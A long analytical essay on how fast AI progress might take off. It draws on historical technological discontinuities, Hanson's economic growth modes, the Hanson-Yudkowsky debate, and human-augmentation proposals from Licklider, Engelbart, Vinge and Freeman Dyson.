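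Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. For decades the record temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. The following year a related material, YBa2Cu3O7, worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, so the discovery also sped up later progress.

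The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. AI Impacts counts it as a 400-year jump over an exponential trend in ship size. However, British warships, which AI Impacts uses as a proxy for ships in general, had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

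The growth equation for self-improving AI also produces a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date whenever r is above 1. The curve for warship size would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and Grace's impression is that not much happened for a while afterwards. Ship size is therefore a precedent for accelerating growth that runs into a limit that was not apparent from the earlier growth.

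Many famous inventions caused no jump on the measures AI Impacts tried. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling before penicillin was widely used. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. Inventions can be important without causing abrupt progress, which is one reason lists of great inventions are a poor guide to how takeoff might go.

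### What selection does to the base rate

A third of the trends in the study jumped, but this doesn't mean that a third of all technologies do, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. According to Discover, AI Impacts offered people between $50 and $500 for strong examples. Nuño Sempere's independent investigation, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, quotes AI Impacts' instructions to look for technologies that may have caused a jump "on any metric".

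Suppose only a tenth of all technological trends contain a large, robust jump, but researchers are four times as likely to choose a trend that has one. They would then find jumps in 31 percent of their sample, almost exactly the share AI Impacts found. For this reason, AI Impacts presents its figures as a loose upper bound. It could also have missed jumps, because it followed some trends only briefly.

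The bias carries over when people reuse the cases. A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that its examples came largely from the AI Impacts project, and that other important technologies had developed without jumps.

The choice of measure also matters, as AI Impacts' breakdown shows. The table counts every jump, including those the researchers did not judge robust.

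| Type of measure | Trends | Share with a jump of 10 years or more | Share with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 81% | 69% |
| A physical quantity, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 50% | 38% |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 33% | 0% |
| Everything else, such as total book production | 8 | 13% | 13% |

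A single feature can jump because one engineer decides to maximise it at the expense of everything else. Measures of overall performance are harder to raise this way, which would suggest that the general usefulness of AI should progress more smoothly than its score on any one test. But six trends are a very small sample. Even if a third of all such measures contained a large jump, a set of six would include none about 9 percent of the time.

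Someone looking for a jump is also more likely to find one if they check more measures. In AI Impacts' sample, the average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or roughly a 1 percent chance in any decade. At that rate, the chance that at least one of twenty unrelated measures jumps within a decade is about 18 percent. AI researchers use far more than twenty tests, so they should expect an occasional jump on one of them even if AI as a whole improves smoothly.

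Despite these problems, the study moved Grace towards thinking that jumps are more common than she had believed, though still not very common. On average, about 14 percent of the progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps.

### Slightly worse versions and thresholds

Christiano gave a general reason in 2018 to expect important technologies to arrive gradually. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make, so somebody will usually make it first. If it is nearly as useful, people will already be using it when the better version appears. He argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

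This argument assumes that many people are trying to build the technology. When few are, progress can jump, as it did with the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War. It fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Many well-funded companies are competing to make AI more useful, so there should be fewer neglected opportunities of this kind in AI.

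Christiano's argument also assumes that a slightly worse version is only slightly less useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, disputes this with the example of a nuclear bomb. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so armies did not spend years using slightly worse nuclear bombs first.

Aircraft could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they had enough range to cross it. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at up to 30 miles per hour in 1903, about the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner six years later, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aircraft gained speed and range over the next 16 years, but they did not affect the record until 1919, when two pilots flew a modified bomber across without stopping, about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

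Anyone following the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump in the transatlantic speed record. Grace similarly argues that people could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles by looking at the speed of rockets, though not from earlier crossing records. An unpowered missile has to be moving at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, so the first one to do it was certain to be much faster than any aircraft.

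Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee. Grace notes that physicists seem to have understood that they were possible only when they were already worth developing on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. *Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* is an imaginary debate between a gradualist and a catastrophist, set before these events. Its lesson is that readers should judge both arguments by what people knew at the time. The gradualist could point to centuries of slow progress, but all of it came from chemistry, so it could not show how much energy was stored in an atomic nucleus.

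For AI, one possible threshold is the point at which self-improvement becomes strong enough to accelerate without more people or chips. Progress might still speed up gradually after that point, just as operators can slowly raise the power of a nuclear reactor even though it runs on a chain reaction. In the worked example with r = 1.2, the acceleration was barely detectable after a year.

Another possible threshold is reliability. An AI researcher that gets stuck once in every project needs a human supervisor, while one that almost never gets stuck can run as thousands of unsupervised copies. This threshold would resemble the one for the range of early aircraft. The output of unsupervised AI research could rise suddenly, but people could anticipate the rise if they recorded how often the systems needed help.

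Christiano's argument therefore makes a jump less likely but doesn't rule one out. He seems to agree, since the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The evolution of human intelligence

The best-known precedent for a sudden leap in intelligence is the human species. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes how humans became much more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, which was very fast compared with earlier evolution. Yet the human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The argument is that if such a modest change can make so large a difference in ability, a modest change to an AI system might also have enormous effects.

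Christiano replies that natural selection did not favour technological ability for its own sake. Chimpanzees may be bad at technology mainly because their ancestors gained little from being good at it. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so an AI with roughly the mental resources of a chimpanzee should be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

This reply could be tested by breeding animals for the missing ability. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* discusses what perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection could achieve. If such selection could make chimpanzees much better at passing on knowledge, then natural selection had left an easy improvement unused, and the human leap came from finally exploiting it. AI developers would probably find such an improvement early, since they are looking for it.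 But if chimpanzees would remain poor at accumulating culture, the benefits of intelligence may arrive late and all at once, in machines as well as animals.

In a variation from the same discussion, the writer imagines breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. The writer expects Christiano would predict much smoother progress than in human evolution, but leans slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. Nobody can run the experiment, so the disagreement rests on intuition.

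Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a different reason to distrust the comparison. The animals in one generation together perform billions of steps of learning, but almost all of what they learn disappears when they die, and only a slight change in inherited traits carries over. Once humans could teach their children, they could pass on knowledge that would previously have been lost. AI developers can already copy everything a trained model has learned, so they should not expect a leap from this cause.

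If an AI system loses what it learns on each job when the job ends, a method for keeping those lessons and sharing them between copies could still have an effect like that of human culture. Pope's argument would then apply to the training of models but not to what they learn on the job.

The timing of human history also suggests that much of our technological progress came from culture. People with brains like ours lived by hunting and gathering for most of the species' existence, and farming began only about 10,000 years ago. Industry followed within the last few centuries, without any comparable change in the brain. Human brains made modern technology possible, but producing it took thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge. A machine could learn from that knowledge immediately.

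### Language, writing and printing

Language, writing and printing made it easier for people to combine what they knew, so they are the nearest historical precedents for an augmented collective. None clearly produced an abrupt rise in human power, although evidence from the distant past is very sparse.

Spoken language left no direct traces, and nobody knows how quickly it developed. Population estimates give a rough idea of how human abilities grew. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) uses estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a figure of about four million by the time farming began.

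These figures imply that the population doubled about every 220,000 years in the earlier period and about every 250,000 years in the later one. Language presumably developed during this time, but the figures show no acceleration. However, three data points could easily miss a burst of growth lasting tens of thousands of years.

Writing arrived more than 5,000 years ago, during the farming era. Hanson lists it with fire, computers and plastics as a great innovation that did not change the growth rate of the world economy. Kokotajlo found that world output doubled unusually fast between 4000 and 3000 BC, around the time of the first scripts, but farming was still spreading then, so the cause of the fast doubling is unclear. Few people could read for thousands of years, so any effect of writing on the economy would probably have been slow.

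Printing is better documented. Before the printing press, the number of books that Western Europe produced doubled about every 104 years. Afterwards it doubled every 43 years, which is about a fivefold increase per century. AI Impacts also measured a jump, but it was not much larger than others in nearby centuries, and data this sparse often stray from a trend by a hundred years of growth. The real price of books fell sharply, although it seems to have dropped by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The clearest effect of printing was faster growth in book production, which lasted for centuries.

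The transatlantic telegraph improved communication much more abruptly. Before 1858, the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message between New York and London. The first cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. Ships were still faster for messages over about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another one worked.

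A sudden improvement in how people are connected does not necessarily cause a sudden improvement in what they achieve together, because they still need time to read, think and reorganise their work around the new connection. Anyone who expects brain implants or better networks to produce a superintelligent group has to explain why these delays would disappear.

Organised science may be the collective improvement that most changed economic growth. According to Hanson, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Output growth later caught up with that rate. He suggests, though he calls the evidence weak, that the industrial economy may grow quickly because networks of specialists spread knowledge by subject, rather than slowly from place to place. If he is right, a new way of organising intellectual work existed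 on a small scale for generations before it transformed the economy.

Population growth also increased collective intelligence, since more people could have more ideas. A report on economic growth from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy argues that growth accelerated until about 1880 because of a feedback loop: more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. In the last century or two, output began to grow faster than population, so greater wealth no longer produced a matching increase in people to come up with ideas. AI could restore the loop if greater output paid for more AI systems that generated new ideas.

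Extending such a curve too far has produced embarrassing predictions before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that fitted a hyperbola to world population. Its title gave the date of "doomsday", when the curve reaches infinity, as Friday 13 November 2026.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson divides the same long history into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. According to his 2008 article, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years after farming began. World output now doubles about every 15 years. Farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and industry by a further factor of about 60.

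If the next change is similar in size, the doubling time will fall from 15 years by a factor of 60 to 250, to between three months and about three weeks. The published article gives a week to a month, which doesn't follow from these figures but roughly fits the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years in Hanson's earlier paper.

That paper fits two models to the data. The first has three modes of growth and allows sharp or smooth transitions between them. The second adds four steadily growing quantities, which requires an extra mode between farming and modern industry.

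| Version | Doubling times so far | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 article | 250,000 years, 900 years, 15 years | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Three modes with adjustable transitions | 224,000 years, 909 years, 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Four modes added together | 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years, 15 years | about 3 weeks to 4 years |

The two formal models fit history almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent, but one predicts a doubling time of about two weeks and the other allows four years. Hanson preferred the three-mode model, although it did worse in a test that used only data up to 1900. In that test, the three-mode model predicted 22-fold growth in world output over the next century and the four-mode model predicted 35-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

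The models are even less reliable about dates. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the three-mode model would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions put it in the second half of this century or later. The data contain only two clear changes in growth rate since humans appeared, and the output figures for most of history are inferred from population.

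Hanson's basic observation still holds despite these problems. The world economy has sped up enormously before, and someone extrapolating farming-era growth would have missed it. Each change also took less time than the economy needed to double once in the era before. The spread of farming took a few millennia and the Industrial Revolution a few centuries. A comparable change today would take less than 15 years.

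He expects the next change to come from machines that can replace human labour, possibly software copies of human brains. They would not have to be smarter than people. Since wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, cheap machine workers could transform economic growth. He calculates that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable acceleration. Within another two years it might grow a million-fold.

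### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the same history

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their arguments. Both accepted that growth had accelerated dramatically before, but they disagreed about which earlier transitions an intelligence explosion would resemble.

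Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed world economic growth for a sustained period.

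His real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for their own thinking. By 1968, his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They used their tools to develop better tools, just as UberTool would, and they were years ahead of almost everyone else. But they did not become radically more productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

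Hanson concludes that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users. A small team that needs the world's help to improve therefore cannot get far ahead of it. He also sees a long-term trend towards shared gains. The earliest form of the life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every competitor, but farming and industry spread much more widely because people could copy one another. If information keeps leaking between competitors, the gains from the next transition should also be widely shared.

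Yudkowsky thought farming was too modest a precedent for AI. He was more interested in the arrival of life and of human brains, when the winners left their competitors far behind. He emphasized recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought recursivity and the advantages that build up from earlier successes explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he could not see why AI systems would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

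Engelbart's failure is good evidence about tools that leave people to do the thinking. His software could help an engineer find and edit a document, but it could not do the engineering. With enough chips, copies of an AI that can do engineering could do the work of a thousand engineers. The AI would still need many small insights, but it might produce them itself instead of waiting for a community of users. This weakens Hanson's analogy most in software, where a machine can test many ideas without outside help, and least in industries that depend on customers, factories and slow physical tests.

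Hanson's point about leaks does not depend on this analogy. Even very fast progress would threaten the balance of power less if rivals could copy it. In *When Is “Soon”?*, he distinguishes a local explosion from a general speeding-up of civilisation, in which 300 years might bring as much change as the last 100,000. In a general speeding-up, everyone's abilities rise together, so people might manage their conflicts faster but in much the same way as their ancestors did.

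### When the technology does the research

People did the research behind every trend that AI Impacts examined. Nuclear bombs and longer bridges, for example, do not help design their successors. The study can therefore give a rough idea of how often human engineering produces a jump, but it cannot measure how progress changes when a technology does some of the engineering itself.

Computers are a partial precedent, because engineers have used them for decades to design better computers. Hanson cites estimates that the performance of computing hardware doubled every one to two years over a long period. That is much faster than growth in the rest of the economy, but the doubling times did not shrink towards zero. People still chose the designs and built and paid for the factories, so computers could improve only as fast as people did this work. This precedent supports expecting gradual progress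 for as long as people remain essential, but it is much less informative once they are not.

One finding from the AI Impacts study could still be useful at that stage. Fifteen of the 38 trends contained a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

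The aircraft and missile examples also suggest watching the inputs to a breakthrough, and not only the record it might break. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring for discontinuities and consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign. They propose that if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, governments should reassess any plans based on slow progress.

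## Proposals to link and augment human minds, from Licklider to Dyson

Language, writing and printing made groups of people more capable, but only over generations. From 1960, several engineers and scientists proposed closer connections, first between people and computers and later between brains. They expected large gains but disagreed about how fast these would come and whether the result would be a superintelligence, a stage on the way to one, or neither.

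### Licklider's temporary partnership

Computers in 1960 could only follow programs that somebody had worked out completely in advance. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates a problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is already over when the computer prints 20 feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to simulate next.

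In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership close enough for a person to think with a computer as with a colleague. People would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot graphs and do the other clerical work between decisions.

Licklider's evidence for the gain was a record he kept of his own work in 1957. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, he spent several hours converting the data to a common form and then saw what he needed to know within seconds.

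If a computer had done all this preparation instantly, Licklider could have done about 6.7 times as much real thinking in a day, the most possible while he still did the other 15 percent of the work himself. A computer that prepared ten times as fast as he did would have raised the amount about 4.3 times. Licklider studied only himself, and he hoped he wasn't typical but feared he might be. The calculation may also understate the gain, because he noticed that he often chose problems whose clerical work was convenient. With better help, he might have attempted more important ones.

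Licklider expected the partnership between humans and computers to be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and cited an Air Force study group that expected them to do significant military problem-solving by 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be "10 or 500". He thought those years should be the most creative in intellectual history. This is an early and unusually clear description of human augmentation as a temporary stage. The 1980 estimate was much too early, so the stage has lasted longer than 15 years.

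Licklider also imagined "thinking centers", libraries with computers in them, connected to each other and to their users by communication lines. His reason was mostly economic. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to leave idle while one person thought, so many people would have to share it. He did not suggest that the people on the network would form a joint mind.

### Engelbart and the improvement of improvement

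In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962) divided the things that extend human ability into four kinds: artifacts, language, methodology and training. People can only take small mental steps, so they solve a complex problem by organising many such steps into a larger process. Engelbart expected any one improvement to set off a chain of others. For example, a computer display might make a new notation practical, and the notation might allow a new working method, which people would then need training to use.

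He described an architect designing a building on a screen. The architect enters an excavation and watches the hillside change, then has the computer check whether sunlight reflected from a window will dazzle drivers on the road above. The computer also simulates the future occupants' day to find where the corridors will get crowded. Finally, the architect saves the design with the reasoning behind it. A builder, a client or another architect can then explore it and attach notes, so the tool serves a group as well as one person.

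In a longer fictional scene, the computer takes the lead, questioning a researcher for about a minute and then proposing a name and a definition for a concept the researcher has been struggling to express. Another program reviews the record of a team's work and picks out the steps that contributed most to the result. Engelbart had no such programs, and wrote the scenes to show where his research might go.

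Engelbart saw no particular reason why the gains from augmentation should not compare with those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. If a horse covers 10 miles an hour and an airliner 500, that gain is fiftyfold. Licklider's record of his working time could not support so high a figure, because it measured only the clerical work a machine might take over. Engelbart was relying on changes in how people think. He believed that raw intelligence was unlikely to be what held people back, but he offered this as a hypothesis and recommended experiments to test it.

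Engelbart's experiments would begin with computer programmers, because a programmer can work alone and it is easy to check whether a program runs. Programmers could also use their improved skills to build the next version of the tools, which Engelbart called a "regenerative feature". He wanted researchers to take the quickest gains first, then use them to pursue the rest. He later extended the idea from programmers to whole organisations. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes the aim as getting smarter and faster at improving how we improve.

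An organisation that keeps getting better at improving can look ordinary for a decade before its growth looks explosive. Suppose one organisation becomes 10 percent more productive every year. A second starts at the same rate, but it also gets better at improving, so its growth rate rises by a tenth each year, to 11 percent, then 12.1. After ten years, the first is 2.6 times as productive as when it started and the second 4.4 times, a gap that better management or luck could explain. After twenty years, the figures are 6.7 and about 134.

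The example assumes that the growth rate keeps rising, but in Engelbart's laboratory the mouse raised output without raising the growth rate. In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky argues that the process never took off because the mouse made people more productive but did little to help them create further gains in productivity.

Engelbart's four categories suggest another reason. A company can buy a mouse in an afternoon, but changing a profession's language, methods and training takes much longer. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, technology was not the main focus of his research, although he is famous for it. Three of the four categories involve people learning something, and if progress depends on all four improving together, the slowest limits how fast it can go.

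### Vinge's case for amplification

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought the same kind of work could lead to a far more abrupt change. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Somebody might build it in a computer. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up". Interfaces might connect people so closely to computers that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

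Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification" and thought this route was very likely much easier than building a machine mind. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people, so building on a human mind should be easier than working out what it is and then constructing another. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

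However, building on something that works is easier only if the builder can get at its parts, and Vinge's survey of brain interfaces shows how hard this is. A link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus, and it might not matter much which neurons it reached, because people can learn to use it. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would have to understand the fine structure of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a channel the brain lacks would be harder still. For that, Vinge suggested placing electrodes while an animal embryo's brain was forming, and he expected no gain in intelligence from the first years of such work.

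His nearer-term projects did not require brain implants. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he wanted decision-support software that users would guide as much as it informed them. He thought office networks could help a team become more effective than its members, for instance by separating people's expertise from their egos. Of everything on his list, he thought the internet was progressing fastest and might produce the singularity first. He offered only modest evidence for this. He believed that computer systems had become so complex that they would have broken down without the help administrators gave one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

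Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He argued that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution could because they can imagine the results of an action instead of waiting for natural selection to test it. Minds that could do this much faster than people would speed up progress again, including progress towards further minds. Like Good's argument, this is a reason to expect rapid change after superhuman intelligence exists. It gives much less reason to think that the internet, which grows by small additions, would suddenly become superhumanly intelligent.

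Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be a safer route than AI, but ended up unsure. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people have evolved a deadly attitude to competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human.

### A spike or a swell

In 1998 a group of writers interested in enhancement argued over how abrupt such a transition would be. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Clemmensen (1998) defended a "spike" against the "swell" that, by his account, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg expected. Clemmensen asked Sandberg to correct any errors in this account.

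| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the transition | One person working with a computer, or at most a few | Much of the research community, or society as a whole |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| What exists afterwards | A single superintelligence, possibly with people incorporated in it | Probably many superintelligences |

Both sides expected people to take part in the process, but they disagreed about whether one discovery in intelligence amplification would be enough to produce the next. Suppose a team of interface specialists finds a better way for people to work with computers. In the spike, the team becomes clever enough to remove whatever limits it next, perhaps by getting more computing power, and then repeats the process. In the swell, the next limit might be a problem in computer networking, which the interface team still can't solve. The team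 publishes its discovery, and a laboratory of network specialists uses it to make the next advance.

Clemmensen admitted that the historical evidence favoured the swell. Movable type, the computer and the graphical user interface all amplified human intelligence, but none set off a runaway increase. He replied that a spike can happen only once, so its absence so far proves nothing. This reply is weak because, if a spike were possible, one would expect to find some smaller bursts that started and then failed, and their size would be informative. The obvious candidate is the burst at Engelbart's laboratory, which was small.

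Sandberg's own case rested on specialisation and on how quickly technologies spread. As knowledge grows, each person can master a smaller share of it, so an ambitious project needs specialists from more fields. A small group that lacks them has to hire them and so stops being small. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep advancing indefinitely would be somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. New technologies were also spreading faster. In Sweden, people joked about rich young professionals with mobile phones in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s the phones were ordinary possessions.

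He thought amplification might not keep people level, because it could help the leaders invent things faster as well as help everyone else learn from them faster. The leaders pull further ahead if their next invention arrives before the last one has spread. If a useful tool takes five years to reach most people and its owners need ten years to develop a better one, the rest of society catches up each time. If the owners need only one year, they will be several generations of tools ahead by the time the first has spread.

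Others in the 1998 discussion supported a gradual path for different reasons. Hanson observed that average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, but at a steady rate. He added that schooling teaches the most valuable ideas first, so its benefits eventually decline. The philosopher Max More thought closer integration of people and machines was the most likely route to superintelligence. He expected it to spread quickly and to produce a surge rather than a break, because even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations.

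Yudkowsky, who was then urging people to bring about the singularity as soon as possible, combined a gradual stage with a sudden one. The first enhanced humans would speed up progress for perhaps a generation. They would then write a self-improving AI, and the rest might take a fraction of a second, though he guessed that last figure without calculating it. The combination matters because Sandberg could be right about augmentation and still wrong about takeoff.

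Vinge answered that he still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, since it would be much safer.

### Intelligence in the network

Versions of the idea that a network might become intelligent differ on what does the thinking. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), George Dyson, a historian of technology and Freeman Dyson's son, attributed it to the machines. He described intelligence evolving in the worldwide network of computers and programs without anyone designing it. In his account, people help the network grow but need not become more intelligent themselves.

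Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cybernetics researcher, has argued instead for a "global brain" made up of people and their computers. Of the two ideas, only his is a proposal for an augmented collective. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen proposed a World Wide Web whose links would grow stronger as people used them, much as connections between neurons do. Readers would reorganise the web by following the links they found useful. If this worked, the system would learn, and every user would benefit from paths that others had found.

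By 2012 Vinge thought that networks of people were the most obviously successful of his routes. He sketched a classification of "group minds" by features such as these:

- who starts the group, and whether its organisation comes from above or below;
- how many members it has, from two people to the seven billion then alive;
- how long it lasts, from seconds to many years;
- how fast it responds, from microseconds to days;
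- who governs it and how they motivate the members;
- how others could attack, infiltrate or misinform it.

The classification helps show why a large group need not be a superintelligence. Wikipedia draws on far more knowledge than any person has, but its volunteers may take hours or days to settle a point. A trading firm's software responds in microseconds, but it has a very narrow goal. A collective superintelligence would need both breadth and speed, and it would have to stay reliable despite attempted sabotage. Vinge had once doubted that anything like Wikipedia could survive vandals, and its success made him more hopeful. He also argued that a public with real-time computing support would be the most powerful intellectual player of 2013 to 2019, but most people would not describe anything from those years that way.

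Alexander Chislenko, one of the writers in the 1998 discussion, expected the gains from better communication to run out once it cost almost nothing to send everything a person can perceive. Video calls have brought much of the world fairly close to that point. The remaining delays are mostly human ones, which the telegraph didn't remove either.

Bostrom reached a similar judgement in *Superintelligence*. He doubted that the internet would become intelligent by accident, when engineers find it so difficult to create machine intelligence on purpose. He thought it more plausible that many people's improvements to search, software agents and the rules by which programs interact would add up, over many years, to a more unified kind of intelligence. He thought better networks and organisations might eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence, but were more likely to help people solve problems,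 including how to build a superintelligence by some other route.

Supporters of networks can respond to Chislenko's limit by arguing that the members of a network are changing as well as the connections. A hundred people working with a million capable AI agents could do much more than the same people with better video calls. This is a good answer, but it makes the network route depend on machine intelligence, so the speed of takeoff would depend mainly on how fast the agents improved.

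### Freeman Dyson's radiotelepathy

Freeman Dyson proposed changing the connection itself. He had written about the idea in his 1997 book *Imagined Worlds*, and he gave a short version with the arithmetic in his answer to a question the website Edge put to scientists, *What Will Change Everything?* (Dyson, 2009). He was 85 and did not expect to see any big changes in science himself, so he answered for his grandchildren. He expected genetics and molecular biology to dominate the next fifty years, followed by neurology.

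Microwaves can pass through a few centimetres of brain tissue without losing much strength, so a transmitter inside the head could reach a receiver outside it. Dyson compared how much each component can carry:

1. A small microwave transmitter has a bandwidth of about a gigahertz, or 10^9 cycles per second.
2. A neuron needs about a kilohertz, or 10^3.
3. One transmitter can therefore carry the activity of 10^9 / 10^3 = 10^6 neurons.
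4. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so 10^11 / 10^6 = 10^5 transmitters inside the brain, with as many receivers outside, could report the activity of all of them.
5. Another 10^5 transmitters outside, with 10^5 receivers inside, could send signals back and control the same neurons.

Each neuron's signal would carry an identifying code. Two people with this equipment could exchange thoughts and feelings directly, which Dyson called radiotelepathy.

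He said that two inventions were missing: a way to convert neural signals directly into radio signals and back, and a way to place microscopic transmitters and receivers inside living brain tissue. He had no idea how anyone would do either, but he expected both before the end of the twenty-first century.

Nearly all the difficulty lies in the missing inventions. A human brain has a volume of roughly 1,300 cubic centimetres, so 100,000 evenly spaced transmitters would sit a little over two millimetres apart. Each would have to collect separate signals from the million neurons around it, a problem radio does not solve. Dyson's calculation also assumes that every transmitter has its own frequency band, but the whole microwave range, up to about 300 gigahertz, has room for only some 300 bands of one gigahertz. Codes can help a receiver tell overlapping signals apart, but they do not create more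 room, so engineers would have to find a way for hundreds of transmitters to share each band. The calculation therefore shows that the amount of information is not absurdly large for radio equipment, but not that the system would work.

Dyson described radiotelepathy as a new form of shared experience, not as a path to superintelligence. A society linked by it would live "in a totally new way", and might use the link for understanding and cooperation or for oppression and hatred. He hoped people would one day feel the joy of a bird in flight and the pain of a hunted deer, and would look after the planet better as a result. His first rule was that everyone should have a guaranteed right to switch off the radio link at any time, with or without cause.

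Others infer that minds linked this way could together form a superintelligence. Vinge had come close to this inference in 1993, when he suggested that strongly superhuman beings would probably communicate far faster than speech and might merge or copy parts of themselves. But a superintelligence might have fast internal links and owe its intelligence to something else. To get from Dyson's proposal to a collective superintelligence, one must also assume that slow communication is the main thing keeping groups of people from thinking much better.

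### Objections to brain links, and the replies

Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that brain implants would lead to superintelligence. Surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and electrodes can shift out of place. A paralysed patient may gain enough to justify these risks, but a healthy person can usually get the information an implant would supply from a screen. Safer methods could weaken this objection, and Dyson's tiny wireless devices would at least avoid cables through the skull. But Dyson said his proposal needed two inventions that nobody had yet made, and one was a safe way to place the devices.

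Even if the surgery were perfectly safe, a faster way to deliver text to the brain would not help people much, because they read slowly due to the time it takes to understand what they read. The eye already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them.

People send information out far more slowly than they take it in. Someone typing 60 words a minute produces about six characters, or roughly 30 bits, a second, and an implant could plausibly improve on that many times over. But faster output helps only when a person already knows what to say and is held up by typing. Licklider's record of his own work shows that he spent most of his time finding and calculating things, which suggests that slow output was not his main problem. A computer can do those tasks without being implanted.

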